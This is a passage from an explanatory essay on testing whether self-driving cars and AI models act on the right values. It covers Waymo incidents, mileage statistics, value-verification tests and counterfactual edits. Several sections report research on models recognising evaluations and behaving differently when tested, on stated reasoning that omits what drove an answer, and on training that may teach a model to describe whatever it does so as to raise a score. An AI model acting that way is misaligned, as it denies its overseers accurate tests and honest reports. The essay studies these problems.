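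None of the violations described in Waymo's filing led to a collision, and Waymo points out that the cars' sensors for detecting people kept working as they passed the buses. Perhaps the cars would have braked for any child they detected. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions a case where a car paused and then set off while a student was crossing, but even then the software may have predicted that the student would be clear in time. However, drivers have to wait for a school bus partly because a child can step out from behind it before anyone sees them. In almost any recording, a car that protects only the children it has detected would look as careful as one that also leaves a margin for hidden children, and the incident reports do not show which of these Waymo's cars do.

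### A child in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran out between two stopped vehicles near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the car's speed as 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier.

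Waymo, quoted by Blad, says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. If this is right, the car's perception and skill were very good.

It is still an open question whether the car was going too fast before the child appeared. There were other children nearby, a crossing guard and a double-parked car, and some drivers would have slowed down for those alone. The car was going 17 mph, which was legal. Based on the rough speeds Waymo gives, if it had been going 15 mph and braked just as hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before it reached her. Whether 17 mph was too fast depends on how much delay one would accept to reduce the risk to a child nobody can see yet. NHTSA is examining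 how Waymo intended its cars to behave around schools at such times, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

### How many miles are enough

Measuring how often cars fail requires counting miles as well as failures. In 2016, the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains the method. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and RAND worked out how many miles without a death would rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. The rule of three applies again here, and dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles, the figure in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016).

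At the time, driving the distance in RAND's study looked unachievable. Fortune (2016) quoted Susan Paddock, who co-wrote the study, as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to Government Technology, and reported more than 200 million in 2026, so one company can now expect to drive that far.

But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so failing this test would be weak evidence that the cars were dangerous. The death rate for human drivers also changes. In 2024 it was about 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would lower the requirement to 250 million.

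Injury rates are much easier to measure than death rates because injuries are more common. RAND gives a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that. Over 200 million miles, human drivers would cause 154 injuries at that rate. If a fleet caused half as many, the 95% interval for its injury rate would run from about 40% to 63% of the human rate, which is clearly lower. Paddock also said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety, but that is truer of deaths than of injuries.

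Waymo claims a far larger difference for pedestrians. In its statement on the school bus recall, quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), the company said it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. The statement includes no method or margin of error, and the margin can be wide for rare events. Suppose human drivers would have had 36 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 3. The ratio would be twelve, but the data would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 4, which would still be a big improvement, to 58.

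Comparing robotaxis with the national rate for human drivers can also be unfair, because that rate includes drunk drivers, country roads and motorways, while a robotaxi company chooses its cities and streets. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. A low total can also hide a change in the kinds of crash. According to a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, self-driving cars seemed to be in rear-end collisions about twice as often as cars with human drivers. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, 25 involved another vehicle running into the back of a test car. Needless braking makes such collisions more likely, and Uber had delayed its cars' emergency braking to avoid it.

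### The case for judging by results

One view is that automated cars should be judged as human drivers are, by how they drive. An examiner watches learners drive without asking why they brake, the state gives them a licence, and the police and insurers then judge them by what they do. Some people drive carefully only because they fear a fine, but this does not make pedestrians less safe. On this view, a fleet that measurably causes less harm than people would on the same streets is the better driver, whatever happens inside its software.

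The argument is strongest within a defined operating area, meaning a fixed set of streets, speeds and weather conditions. Uber's test cars, for instance, could drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped, at up to 45 mph and never in heavy rain or snow. When conditions stay the same, past results predict future ones well. Skalse and Abate's guarantee for unchanged conditions supports this, at least under ideal assumptions.

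The realistic alternative to an imperfect automated car is an imperfect human driver. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that its cars do better around school buses than people do, and mentioned more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. That is a raw count, and a fair comparison would need to account for how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. If the claim is right, keeping the cars off the road until someone can explain their values would put more children at risk. RAND says that imperfect cars might improve faster on the road and so save more lives overall, but that a public backlash against early crashes could stop the industry altogether.

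This argument is convincing for everyday risks on familiar streets. A pedestrian choosing which car to cross in front of should prefer the one with the better crash record.

### What the totals leave out

A short driving test is enough for people because the examiner can assume a lot about them, but an examiner has no grounds for assuming the same about software. This makes the comparison with a driving licence weaker than it looks. For example, examiners don't check whether a learner would stop for a man lying in the road, since practically anyone who stops for pedestrians would. Armstrong and Mindermann found that people rely on shared assumptions like this whenever they judge each other's motives.

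Unlike one person's bad habit, a software fault can also affect every car in a fleet. Waymo estimated that the school bus defect was present in 100% of the systems it recalled. The defect caused no collisions, so it would not have shown up in the injury statistics. Conflicts between goals are rare, so a fleet could resolve all of them badly and still have a very low average injury rate.

Software updates make miles driven on older versions less informative about the current one. A company's total mileage covers many versions, and Waymo's record up to August 2025 included no driving by the release that caused the trouble at school buses. Suppose a release covers 20 million miles before the next one replaces it. Even if it were as deadly as human drivers, there would be about an 80% chance that it caused no deaths. It would cause about 15 injuries, so the company could notice a large drop in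 safety, but probably not a small one.

The record also leaves out some conditions. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out the traffic lights. The following June, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because they might drive into construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). These failures look more like missing skills or rules than bad priorities, but they show that conditions in an operating area can change even when its boundaries on the map stay fixed.

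Engineers can address these problems by limiting where the cars drive, watching them closely and repairing what goes wrong. On 22 September 2025, Waymo's own monitoring detected the first case of a car pulling away too early from a school bus, before any police citation. Every affected car had new software eight weeks later. No one can correct 3,000 human drivers that quickly. A writer in IEEE Spectrum, who thinks that failures of these systems are very hard to predict, wants regulators to set the operating boundaries and companies to keep updating their models as streets and vehicles change.

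The usual fallbacks also have problems. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain can block a fire engine, and if the car consults a person instead, that person can give the wrong answer, as happened in Austin. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote staff.

Monitoring and repair work best when a fault causes minor incidents before serious ones. The school bus defect caused violations in which nobody was hurt, but they continued even after the fix passed its checks. In Tempe, Uber removed the one-second delay only after a woman had died. To find a wrong priority before it hurts someone, engineers have to deliberately create situations in which the system's priorities conflict.

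## Tests designed to tell the two apart

When engineers stage a scene that puts a car's priorities in conflict, the details of the scene determine whether the test can tell different priorities apart. In the braking example, a driver who gives up 2 seconds to avoid a 1% risk of hitting someone must regard a collision as worse than 200 seconds of delay, but weights of 300 and 1,000 both fit. If the person stands a little farther from the kerb, so that the risk is 0.4%, braking makes sense only if the weight is above 2/0.004, or 500. A driver with a weight of 300 drives on and a driver with a weight of 1,000 brakes, so one observation at this risk separates them, which another million recordings at 1% would not do.

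An observer who can set the risk can narrow down the weight quickly. If the weight is between 200 and 1,000,000, a risk of 0.014% puts the threshold at about 14,000. Whatever the driver does, the ratio of the highest possible weight to the lowest then falls from 5,000 to about 71. Seven scenes chosen in this way bring the highest and lowest possible weights within 7% of each other. This assumes that the driver never makes a mistake and can judge a risk to a thousandth of a percentage point.

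A developer may not need to know the exact weight. If the car should brake at a risk of 0.4% and drive on at 0.1%, one scene at each risk is enough to check that its weight is between 500 and 2,000.

### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the fewest questions that would settle whether a robot's values match a person's. They call the result a "driver's test" because the same questions should work for every robot. They count a robot as aligned if, from every possible starting situation, it does within a chosen tolerance ε of the best any policy could do under the person's reward function. This definition doesn't depend on the robot's reasons, but it does cover situations such as a man lying in the lane.

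The method assumes that the person and the robot both score outcomes by adding up the same features, each multiplied by a weight. For example, the features might be seconds of delay, with weight *d*, and collisions, with weight *c*, where a higher weight means the feature counts as worse. If a person brakes to avoid a 1% risk of a collision and accepts 2 seconds of delay, then 0.01*c* − 2*d* > 0. On a graph of *c* against *d*, the weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a straight line. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the region on one side of it is called a half-space.

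Each situation in which the person prefers one action to another adds a half-space of possible weights. A robot is aligned if its weights lie in all of these half-spaces. If the person brakes at 1% and at 0.4% but drives on at 0.1%, the half-spaces overlap in a wedge where *c* is between 500 and 2,000 times *d*. The inequalities are strict, so a robot whose weights are all zero does not count as aligned.

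Many of the questions are then redundant. For example, any robot that gives the right answers at 0.4% and 0.1% will also brake at 1%. Brown and colleagues find redundant questions by removing one inequality at a time and using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to check whether the remaining inequalities already guarantee it. A million recorded stops at a 1% risk all produce the same inequality, and this procedure removes every copy.

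The tester can ask two kinds of questions. In a preference question, the robot picks the better of two complete trips. Two preference questions are enough in one small grid world, where a robot should reach a green square without entering water. The tester asks whether the robot would rather finish than wander over more dry squares, and whether it would rather cross dry squares than water. In an action question, the tester puts the robot in a situation and watches what it does.

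Brown and colleagues prove that action questions alone cannot give exact verification. They consider a robot that acts at random. If it has two options in each of 20 scenes and only one is right, it passes with a probability of about one in a million. More scenes lower that probability but never make it zero. Most developers could accept a one-in-a-million chance. A more practical difficulty is that an action depends on what the robot plans to do next. A car that stops short of the fallen man may be protecting him, or may be about to reverse and take a quicker street. A preference question avoids this difficulty because it specifies both trips from start to finish.

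In trials on simulated grids, action questions still caught nearly all the misaligned robots when the researchers chose the scenes well. When they picked scenes where the right action was far better than the average one, they needed many more questions, because many of those scenes tested the same thing.

Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a simple driving simulator, where each question showed two possible paths past another car. At first, a program stood in for the human, answering up to 100 preference questions according to a hidden reward function drawn at random. The researchers built tests from its answers, leaving out duplicates, close calls and redundant questions, and used them to classify a large set of other reward functions, about half of them aligned. The best tests classified every one correctly, and one of these had only six questions.

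That is an impressive reduction, but the standard of correctness was narrow. A reward function counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden one on every clear-cut question in a pool of more than 1,000 generated by the same procedure. The test therefore showed that six questions could replace about a thousand of the same kind, and no trained network was tested.

With real human preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%, where guessing would have scored about 50%. The researchers supplied these preferences themselves. They also decided which reward functions were really aligned, by judging whether the best path under each one seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it leaves out situations that reasonable driving seldom reaches, such as the one with the fallen man. The 72% therefore measures agreement with labels that may be wrong.

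The guarantees assume that the robot is rational, meaning it always takes the best action by its own reward function. They also assume that this function uses the same features as the person's. Rationality lets the tester infer from a few answers what the robot will do elsewhere. Without an assumption like this, Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies, and two systems can agree throughout the test yet differ afterwards.

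The shape-braking car violates the assumption of shared features. Its braking depends on upright shapes at crossings, which are not on the person's list, so no values of *c* and *d* describe it. The car will still answer all the questions correctly if each shows an upright pedestrian on a crossing. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be complicated, and that newer methods let a robot detect when its features cannot explain what a person wants. Such methods help when the robot lacks a feature, but they help less when a wrong feature has explained everything so far.

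Brown and colleagues prove that a more powerful tester can use two queries to verify a rational robot, within the tolerance, in every environment with the same situations and rewards, even if the available actions and their consequences change. The tester rescales the person's rewards so that the worst situation scores 0 and the best scores 1. In every other situation, the robot can then either stay for good or accept a gamble that leads to the best situation with probability α and otherwise to the worst.

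For a situation that the person scores at 0.3, an aligned robot should refuse the gamble if α is slightly below 0.3 and accept it if α is slightly above. One query sets α slightly below the person's score for each situation, and the other sets it slightly above, so a robot that passes both must score every situation almost as the person does. In each query, α differs from the person's score by ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the two values of α for the situation scored at 0.3 are 0.2995 and 0.3005.

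The theorem replaces a test of every environment with a test of every situation. Each of its two queries asks for the robot's choice in every situation, so a world with a million situations requires about two million answers. The tester must also know the person's exact score for each situation and build a world in which pressing a pedal leads to the best possible outcome 30% of the time and to something like a fatal crash the rest. Brown and colleagues call this tester "omnipotent".

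### Changing one fact at a time

Testers can change one fact in a scene and compare the system's responses before and after. The action should change if the fact matters morally and stay the same otherwise. Moving the coin in CoinRun was one such change. A car that protects people should still brake when engineers lay the pedestrian down in the lane, but it need not brake for a cardboard figure, provided it can tell the figure isn't a person. A car that brakes only for the shape of a standing person would brake for the cardboard figure and not for the pedestrian lying down.

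Testers need both edits that should change the car's decision and edits that should not. A car that brakes for everything will stop for the man in the lane, and a car that ignores the edit will pass every pair in which the decision should stay the same. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) calculates how well a system can score without using the changed fact. Roughly, this is the score it would get by always giving the answer that is most often right. If 70% of the edited scenes call for braking, a car that always brakes scores 70%, so only a higher score is evidence that a car uses the changed fact.

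Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and it appeals to them because they need to know only how two responses should be related, not what either should be. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists rules of both kinds for simulated driving. A car should slow down when day turns to night, and a car that is avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when the tester adds other actors. The steering rule is doubtful if taken literally, because an added actor might be in the car's path.

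Researchers have recently begun to edit real driving images in this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a set that includes 193 images with a green light changed to red and 145 with a pedestrian added. In the examples shown, the planned path then became shorter or included braking. These examples are hand-picked successes, so they show that a planner can respond to the right fact, but not how often it does.

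In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes, filled each gap with realistic background, and measured how far the path planned by the driving model Alpamayo 1 moved. The most influential object was a car in 37% of scenes, a person in 23% and a traffic light in 20%, which is roughly what one would hope. In one scene it was a tennis racket, but that result may be noise, because only about 40% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there when the researchers reran the model with different random seeds. They also blanked out every camera except the front one. The preprint has a placeholder where one result should be.

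Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, edited accident videos to hide the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decision to stop, slow down or keep going mainly when the cause was hidden. Most of the models, which take in both images and text and are small by current standards, did not show this pattern. One with 3 billion parameters changed its decision 45.7% of the time with the cause hidden, 45.7% with an irrelevant object hidden and 45.8% with a patch of background hidden.

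Oh and Lee also trained versions of the models to consider, before deciding, whether the accident would have happened without its cause. This made the models more cautious but no better at telling when caution was needed. In ordinary videos with no accident, the 3-billion-parameter model chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with this training and 25% without it. In a test with only dangerous scenes, the added caution could have looked like progress.

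*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects in nuScenes driving scenes by how they affect what the car does. A green light affects it now, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could soon affect it, and a parked van may be only a distractor. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of questions about these roles correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing.

Some questions described a change to the scene, such as a red light instead of a green one, and asked for a new path. Most models either overreacted or kept to the old path. The most accurate planner was off by an average of 0.68 metres in the recorded scenes and 2.90 metres when the question described a change. However, Chembu and colleagues changed only the text. The camera images still showed a green light, and a model that relies on the images over the text isn't obviously wrong.

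When a scene is described entirely in text, a tester can change one detail and keep the rest the same. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a statement about who the pedestrian was to 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross. Qwen-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, stopped 92% of the time when the text gave no gender and 61% when it described a woman. Mentioning gender at all may explain part of the drop, but the rate for women was also significantly lower than the rate for men. The model stopped 10% of the time for a paralysed pedestrian. The much larger GPT-4o nearly always stopped, regardless of who was crossing.

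Human drivers have biases of this kind too. Yoldas and colleagues cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer for a car to stop. A network that copied this bias would match recordings of those drivers better than one that treated everyone alike, so it would score higher on a validation test.

### Whose answers count as correct

Someone has to decide which facts should matter, and this can be hard even when nobody disagrees about values. Chembu and colleagues had a language model draft their labels. Human reviewers then corrected the labels in 46% of the scenes, mostly by reclassifying a supposed cause as a distractor.

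Yoldas and colleagues assume that a pedestrian's personal characteristics should make no difference to whether a car stops. That is hard to dispute for religion or skin tone, but it is too simple for age and disability, because a careful driver gives extra room to a small child or a blind person who may not notice the car. Stopping more often for a blind pedestrian may therefore not be bias, although stopping less often for a paralysed one is clearly wrong.

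The best-known attempt to collect answers from the public is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published an analysis of about 40 million of these choices, from 233 countries and territories. On average, people preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women over men and people of high status over people of low status. Yoldas and colleagues would treat these last two distinctions as bias at a crossing. Preferences varied by region, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

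Critics doubt that anyone should program a car from these results. The visitors selected themselves, and many were young men. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the website forced people to discriminate, and found that most people chose to treat both groups equally when given that option. A German government commission had already concluded in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition in an unavoidable accident. The dilemmas also assume that the car knows who will die. Real drivers mostly choose speeds and distances without knowing whether anyone is at risk, as the Waymo car in Santa Monica did before the child ran out.

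When people disagree, a common test can be impossible because their answers require weights in opposite half-spaces. If one person brakes at a 0.4% risk and another drives on, the first person's test requires *c* to be more than 500 times *d* and the second person's requires it to be less, so no robot can pass both. A test limited to questions on which they agree, such as the one at 1%, would pass robots with either person's weights. This matters little for the fallen man, since hardly anyone disputes that a car should stop for him. But a developer deciding how slowly a car should pass a school has to choose an answer and defend it.

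### When a system can recognise a test

Cases that tell the two apart tend to be unusual, and an unusual scene may look like a test. Evaluation awareness is behaviour that depends on signs of a test, and Santos-Grueiro distinguishes two sources of it. A self-driving car might brake partly because of a texture found only in simulated images, which is an ordinary failure to generalise. A language model might instead behave well because it infers that someone is checking, and the test results would look the same in both cases.

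Most of the evidence concerns language models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the precise purpose of alignment tests when shown their transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable models can often recognise an evaluation.

A model can recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance of more than 1%. It also cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being in a test had limited effect on their behaviour. These results are reassuring, but a model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six openly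 available models, internal signs of awareness only partly matched what the models wrote.

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and use. A system can learn which condition it is in only from its observations, so its actions cannot carry more information about the condition than its observations do. If *I* is the information in the observations, then

V ≤ √(2*I*).

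V is the total variation distance, which *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *I* is measured in nats and equals ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when the observations always reveal the condition.

If the observations carry 0.02 nats of information about whether the car is being tested, V is at most √0.04, or 0.2, so a car that brakes in 90% of test situations must brake in at least 70% of situations in use. A cue that correctly distinguishes tests from use 60% of the time carries about 0.02 nats. A car that braked only when this cue suggested a test would brake 60% of the time in tests and 40% in use, and this difference of 20 percentage points is almost exactly the most the bound allows. Above 0.5 nats, the bound allows any difference.

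The calculation assumes that tests and use are equally likely, and when they are not, the limit it gives can be too low. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), which proves a similar bound for differences in risk, notes that the information corresponds to a different quantity when the two are not equally likely. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 is a test and the system recognises every one. Its observations then carry only about 0.008 nats, and the formula would limit V to 0.13, even though the system could behave completely differently in tests and in use. Evaluators therefore have to calculate *I* as though half of all situations were tests.

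Tests with many separating cases are also easier to recognize as tests. If half the test scenes contain a person lying in the road and almost none do in use, that fact alone provides about 0.22 nats of information about whether a scene is a test, and the limit on V rises to 0.66. Some of the difference in behavior would be harmless, because a good car brakes more often when more people are lying in front of it.

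Making the tests resemble ordinary use lowers *I*, but the bound applies to overall action frequencies, which can barely change even when behaviour in rare situations differs greatly. Suppose a person is lying in the road in one situation in 1,000, both in tests and in use, and a car can recognise a test only in those situations. It stops for every such person in tests and for none in use. On average, its observations carry about 0.0007 nats of information about whether it is being tested. The bound limits V to 0.04, and the car's overall braking frequency differs by only 0.001 between tests and use.

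The danger is greater if the situation is rarer in tests than in use, because a test may then never include it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* models this case.

Evaluators can apply the bound separately to the scenes they care about most. For example, they might edit a fallen man into recordings of normal traffic on a familiar street, then estimate how much the edited images reveal about whether the car is being tested. If the estimate is 0.02 nats, the car could still stop for him 20 percentage points less often in use than in the test.

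## What systems say about their reasons

The incident reports on school buses could not show whether Waymo's cars leave a margin for children they have not detected. It would help if a car's software could explain its driving. Suppose a car slows beside a row of parked vans and its software displays "I slowed because a child may run out," the same reason a careful driver would give.

The sentence is weaker evidence if the software would often display it when the car had slowed for something else. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the car slowed for a possible child or for the narrow gap between the vans. If the software displays the sentence 90% of the time when a possible child was the reason and 10% of the time when the gap was, reading it should raise the engineer's confidence in the child explanation from 50% to 90%. If the software instead displays it 80% of the time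 when the gap was the reason, because people usually mention children when they write about parked vans, confidence should rise only to 53%. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a system's stated reasons are the ones that produced its output.

### A driving model that produces reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model that produces sentences of this kind. The model takes in two seconds of video from two front cameras, along with the car's recent motion, and generates a short text that gives a driving decision and its causes. A separate part of the network then uses the video, the motion and the text to plan about six seconds of driving. The text can therefore affect the planned path, but it doesn't have to, because the planner also has direct access to the video.

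The model learned to explain driving from 700,000 video segments, each paired with an explanation. Human annotators watched the two seconds before the driver acted and marked the objects that might matter. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote an explanation that cited only the marked objects. This order kept them from citing anything the driver could not have seen yet. Models such as GPT-5 followed a similar procedure to produce explanations in bulk.

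Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, though. If a driver slowed beside the vans out of habit, an annotator who noticed a football might still write that the driver slowed because a child could run out. The model learns to give the explanation a careful onlooker would give, which may not be the driver's actual reason.

NVIDIA uses a simple program to score whether the text matches the path. The program converts the path into basic manoeuvres such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", works out from the text which manoeuvre the car should be making, and compares the two. It gives 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or if it can't find a decision in the text. This catches cases where the text says the car will stop but the path keeps going. But the program doesn't check the reason, so "slowing because a child may run out" and "slowing for the speed bump" both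 score 1 if the path slows down.

Another score does cover the reason. A second AI model compares the text with the reference explanation and grades it from 0 to 5, where 5 means that the behaviour and its causes fully agree. This model is not given the path, so a car could slow because of the narrow gap, produce a text about the child that the annotator also mentioned, and get full marks on both scores.

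NVIDIA used both scores as rewards in further training, and reports that the reasoning grade then rose by 45% and the agreement score by 37%. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the earlier version sometimes named causes that were not in the scene or contradicted its own path. But a model can also raise its agreement score by learning to describe whatever it is about to do.

Training on explanations did improve the driving. NVIDIA compared three versions of a small model by measuring how far the best of six proposed paths was from the recorded one in difficult scenes. The average was 0.99 metres for a version trained on paths alone, 0.93 for one that also learned to name the manoeuvres, and 0.87 for one that learned full explanations. So about half of the gain came from naming manoeuvres without giving reasons. The rest suggests that the reasons contain useful information, but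 an average over many scenes is little evidence of why the car made any particular stop. Learning to name hazards could also improve how a network processes images, even if the words it produces while driving have no effect on the path.

### Explanations without a view of the road

One way to check an explanation is to take away the information it is supposed to be based on. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench to do this for models that process both images and text. It has 20,498 questions and answers based on 19,200 video frames, and covers perception, prediction, planning and explanation. They asked the questions in 17 settings, including clear images, damaged images and no images.

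Models often gave plausible answers without proper visual evidence, according to the summary in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025). This was partly because the data had the same kind of imbalance that let a network without cameras score well on nuScenes. In one multiple-choice set about what the car was doing, "Going Straight" was the correct answer about 78.6% of the time.

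This means that an explanation can sound right when the system had no access to the facts it cites, so an engineer can't judge faithfulness from how sensible it sounds. It doesn't prove that the models ignore images when they have them. A person asked to guess why a car slowed outside a school would probably mention children too, and might well look properly if given a photograph. The object-removal experiment by Panda and colleagues on Alpamayo 1, a model from the same NVIDIA family, is better evidence about what affects a path, because it measured the path itself.

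### The facsimile problem

Much more research of this kind concerns language models and moral questions. In a paper in *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, including Gabriel, distinguished moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The shape-braking car performs well at crossings but isn't competent in this sense.

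Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the main obstacle to telling whether a system has learned the values behind its outputs or only reproduces the outputs. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) summarises the problem: nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer presents. For example, people who write that a driver should stop for a pedestrian usually add that a life matters more than a delay. A model trained on their writing could reproduce both the verdict and the reason without the reason influencing the verdict.

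Haas and colleagues therefore call for adversarial tests, which try to show that a model's good answers come from something other than the relevant considerations. For example, a tester could describe a small figure at a crossing, mention that it is a cardboard advertisement, and add that a cyclist is riding close behind the car. A model that has merely copied the usual answer would recommend braking hard. Because a facsimile would probably fail such a test, passing it helps to confirm that the model is competent, and does so much more than passing a standard dilemma, which a facsimile would also be expected to pass.

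Other experiments have shown that written reasoning can omit what determined an answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and wrote explanations that supported the choice without mentioning the pattern. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that work through a problem in writing before they answer.

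Henselmans and colleagues looked for a related mismatch in nine recent models, using 200 moral dilemmas with no obvious answer. They separated the reasoning a model produced before its verdict from the justification it gave with the verdict. A judge model classified each text by its main type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. In every model where they could compare the two texts, the main type of argument differed in at least 20% of the dilemmas.

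Some of these differences must come from the classification, since the types overlap and one text can contain several. A person may also reach a decision by thinking about consequences and then sincerely defend it by citing a rule. Still, an engineer who read only the justification would often get a different account from one who read the reasoning. Some companies restrict access to the reasoning, so the engineer may have only the justification to read. Henselmans and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 out of this comparison because OpenAI encrypts the model's reasoning, and they had only summaries of the reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

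They also questioned each model about the weak points of its argument, on the theory that a facsimile should fail when someone challenges the individual steps. The models mostly answered well. This is weaker evidence of competence than the theory suggests, because language models also learn from people's objections and replies, and could reproduce those too.

### Noticing what matters

Written dilemmas usually include only the facts that matter, but a driver has to notice a football among shop signs, drizzle and parked vans. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can pick out the relevant facts in a text that also contains irrelevant ones.

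In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 dilemmas from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and listed what other information would help. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs. Four of the six models did significantly better than the human group at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

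For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the human responses at identifying what mattered. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a coefficient β of −0.35, which gives an estimated probability of about 41% that judges prefer its response to the human one, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−β)). In the first experiment, the best model, GPT-4o, had a coefficient of 0.33, or about 58%.

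The change is real but fairly modest, and the other three models showed no significant difference from people. The human responses also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several for each case but took only the first from each model. They did this in both experiments, so this advantage can't easily explain why the results changed. Professional philosophers, whom the researchers added to the second experiment, did no better than anyone else, which is more worrying. Either philosophical training doesn't help with everyday cases or the judges couldn't recognise the skill the test was meant to measure. All six models are now several generations old.

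Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since argued that such pessimism goes too far. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers wrote a list of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Even leading models typically covered only 60% to 75% of the points in their free-form answers. Zhu and Lazar instead gave the models the philosophers' own task, which was to write the list. These are the results for four of the models on 100 dilemmas:

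| Model | Philosophers' points covered when writing a list | Covered in a free-form answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The format of the answer made a large difference. Zhu and Lazar point out that a good analysis doesn't have to mention every consideration, and that nobody has measured how people would score on the free-form task. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. When they had AI models rewrite those criteria, the average score for free-form answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

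This is a good reason not to treat 70% as a failing grade. The new scores are also hard to interpret, because more general criteria are easier for any model to meet. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, so the test hardly distinguishes them.

The gap between the two columns is the most informative result about what governs a model's choices. LLaMA 3.2 3B could list four-fifths of the philosophers' points, but it left out many of them when it had to analyse the case. Its ability to list them is strong evidence that the model *represents* the relevant values, which is different from being governed by them. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

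### Comparing explanations with choices

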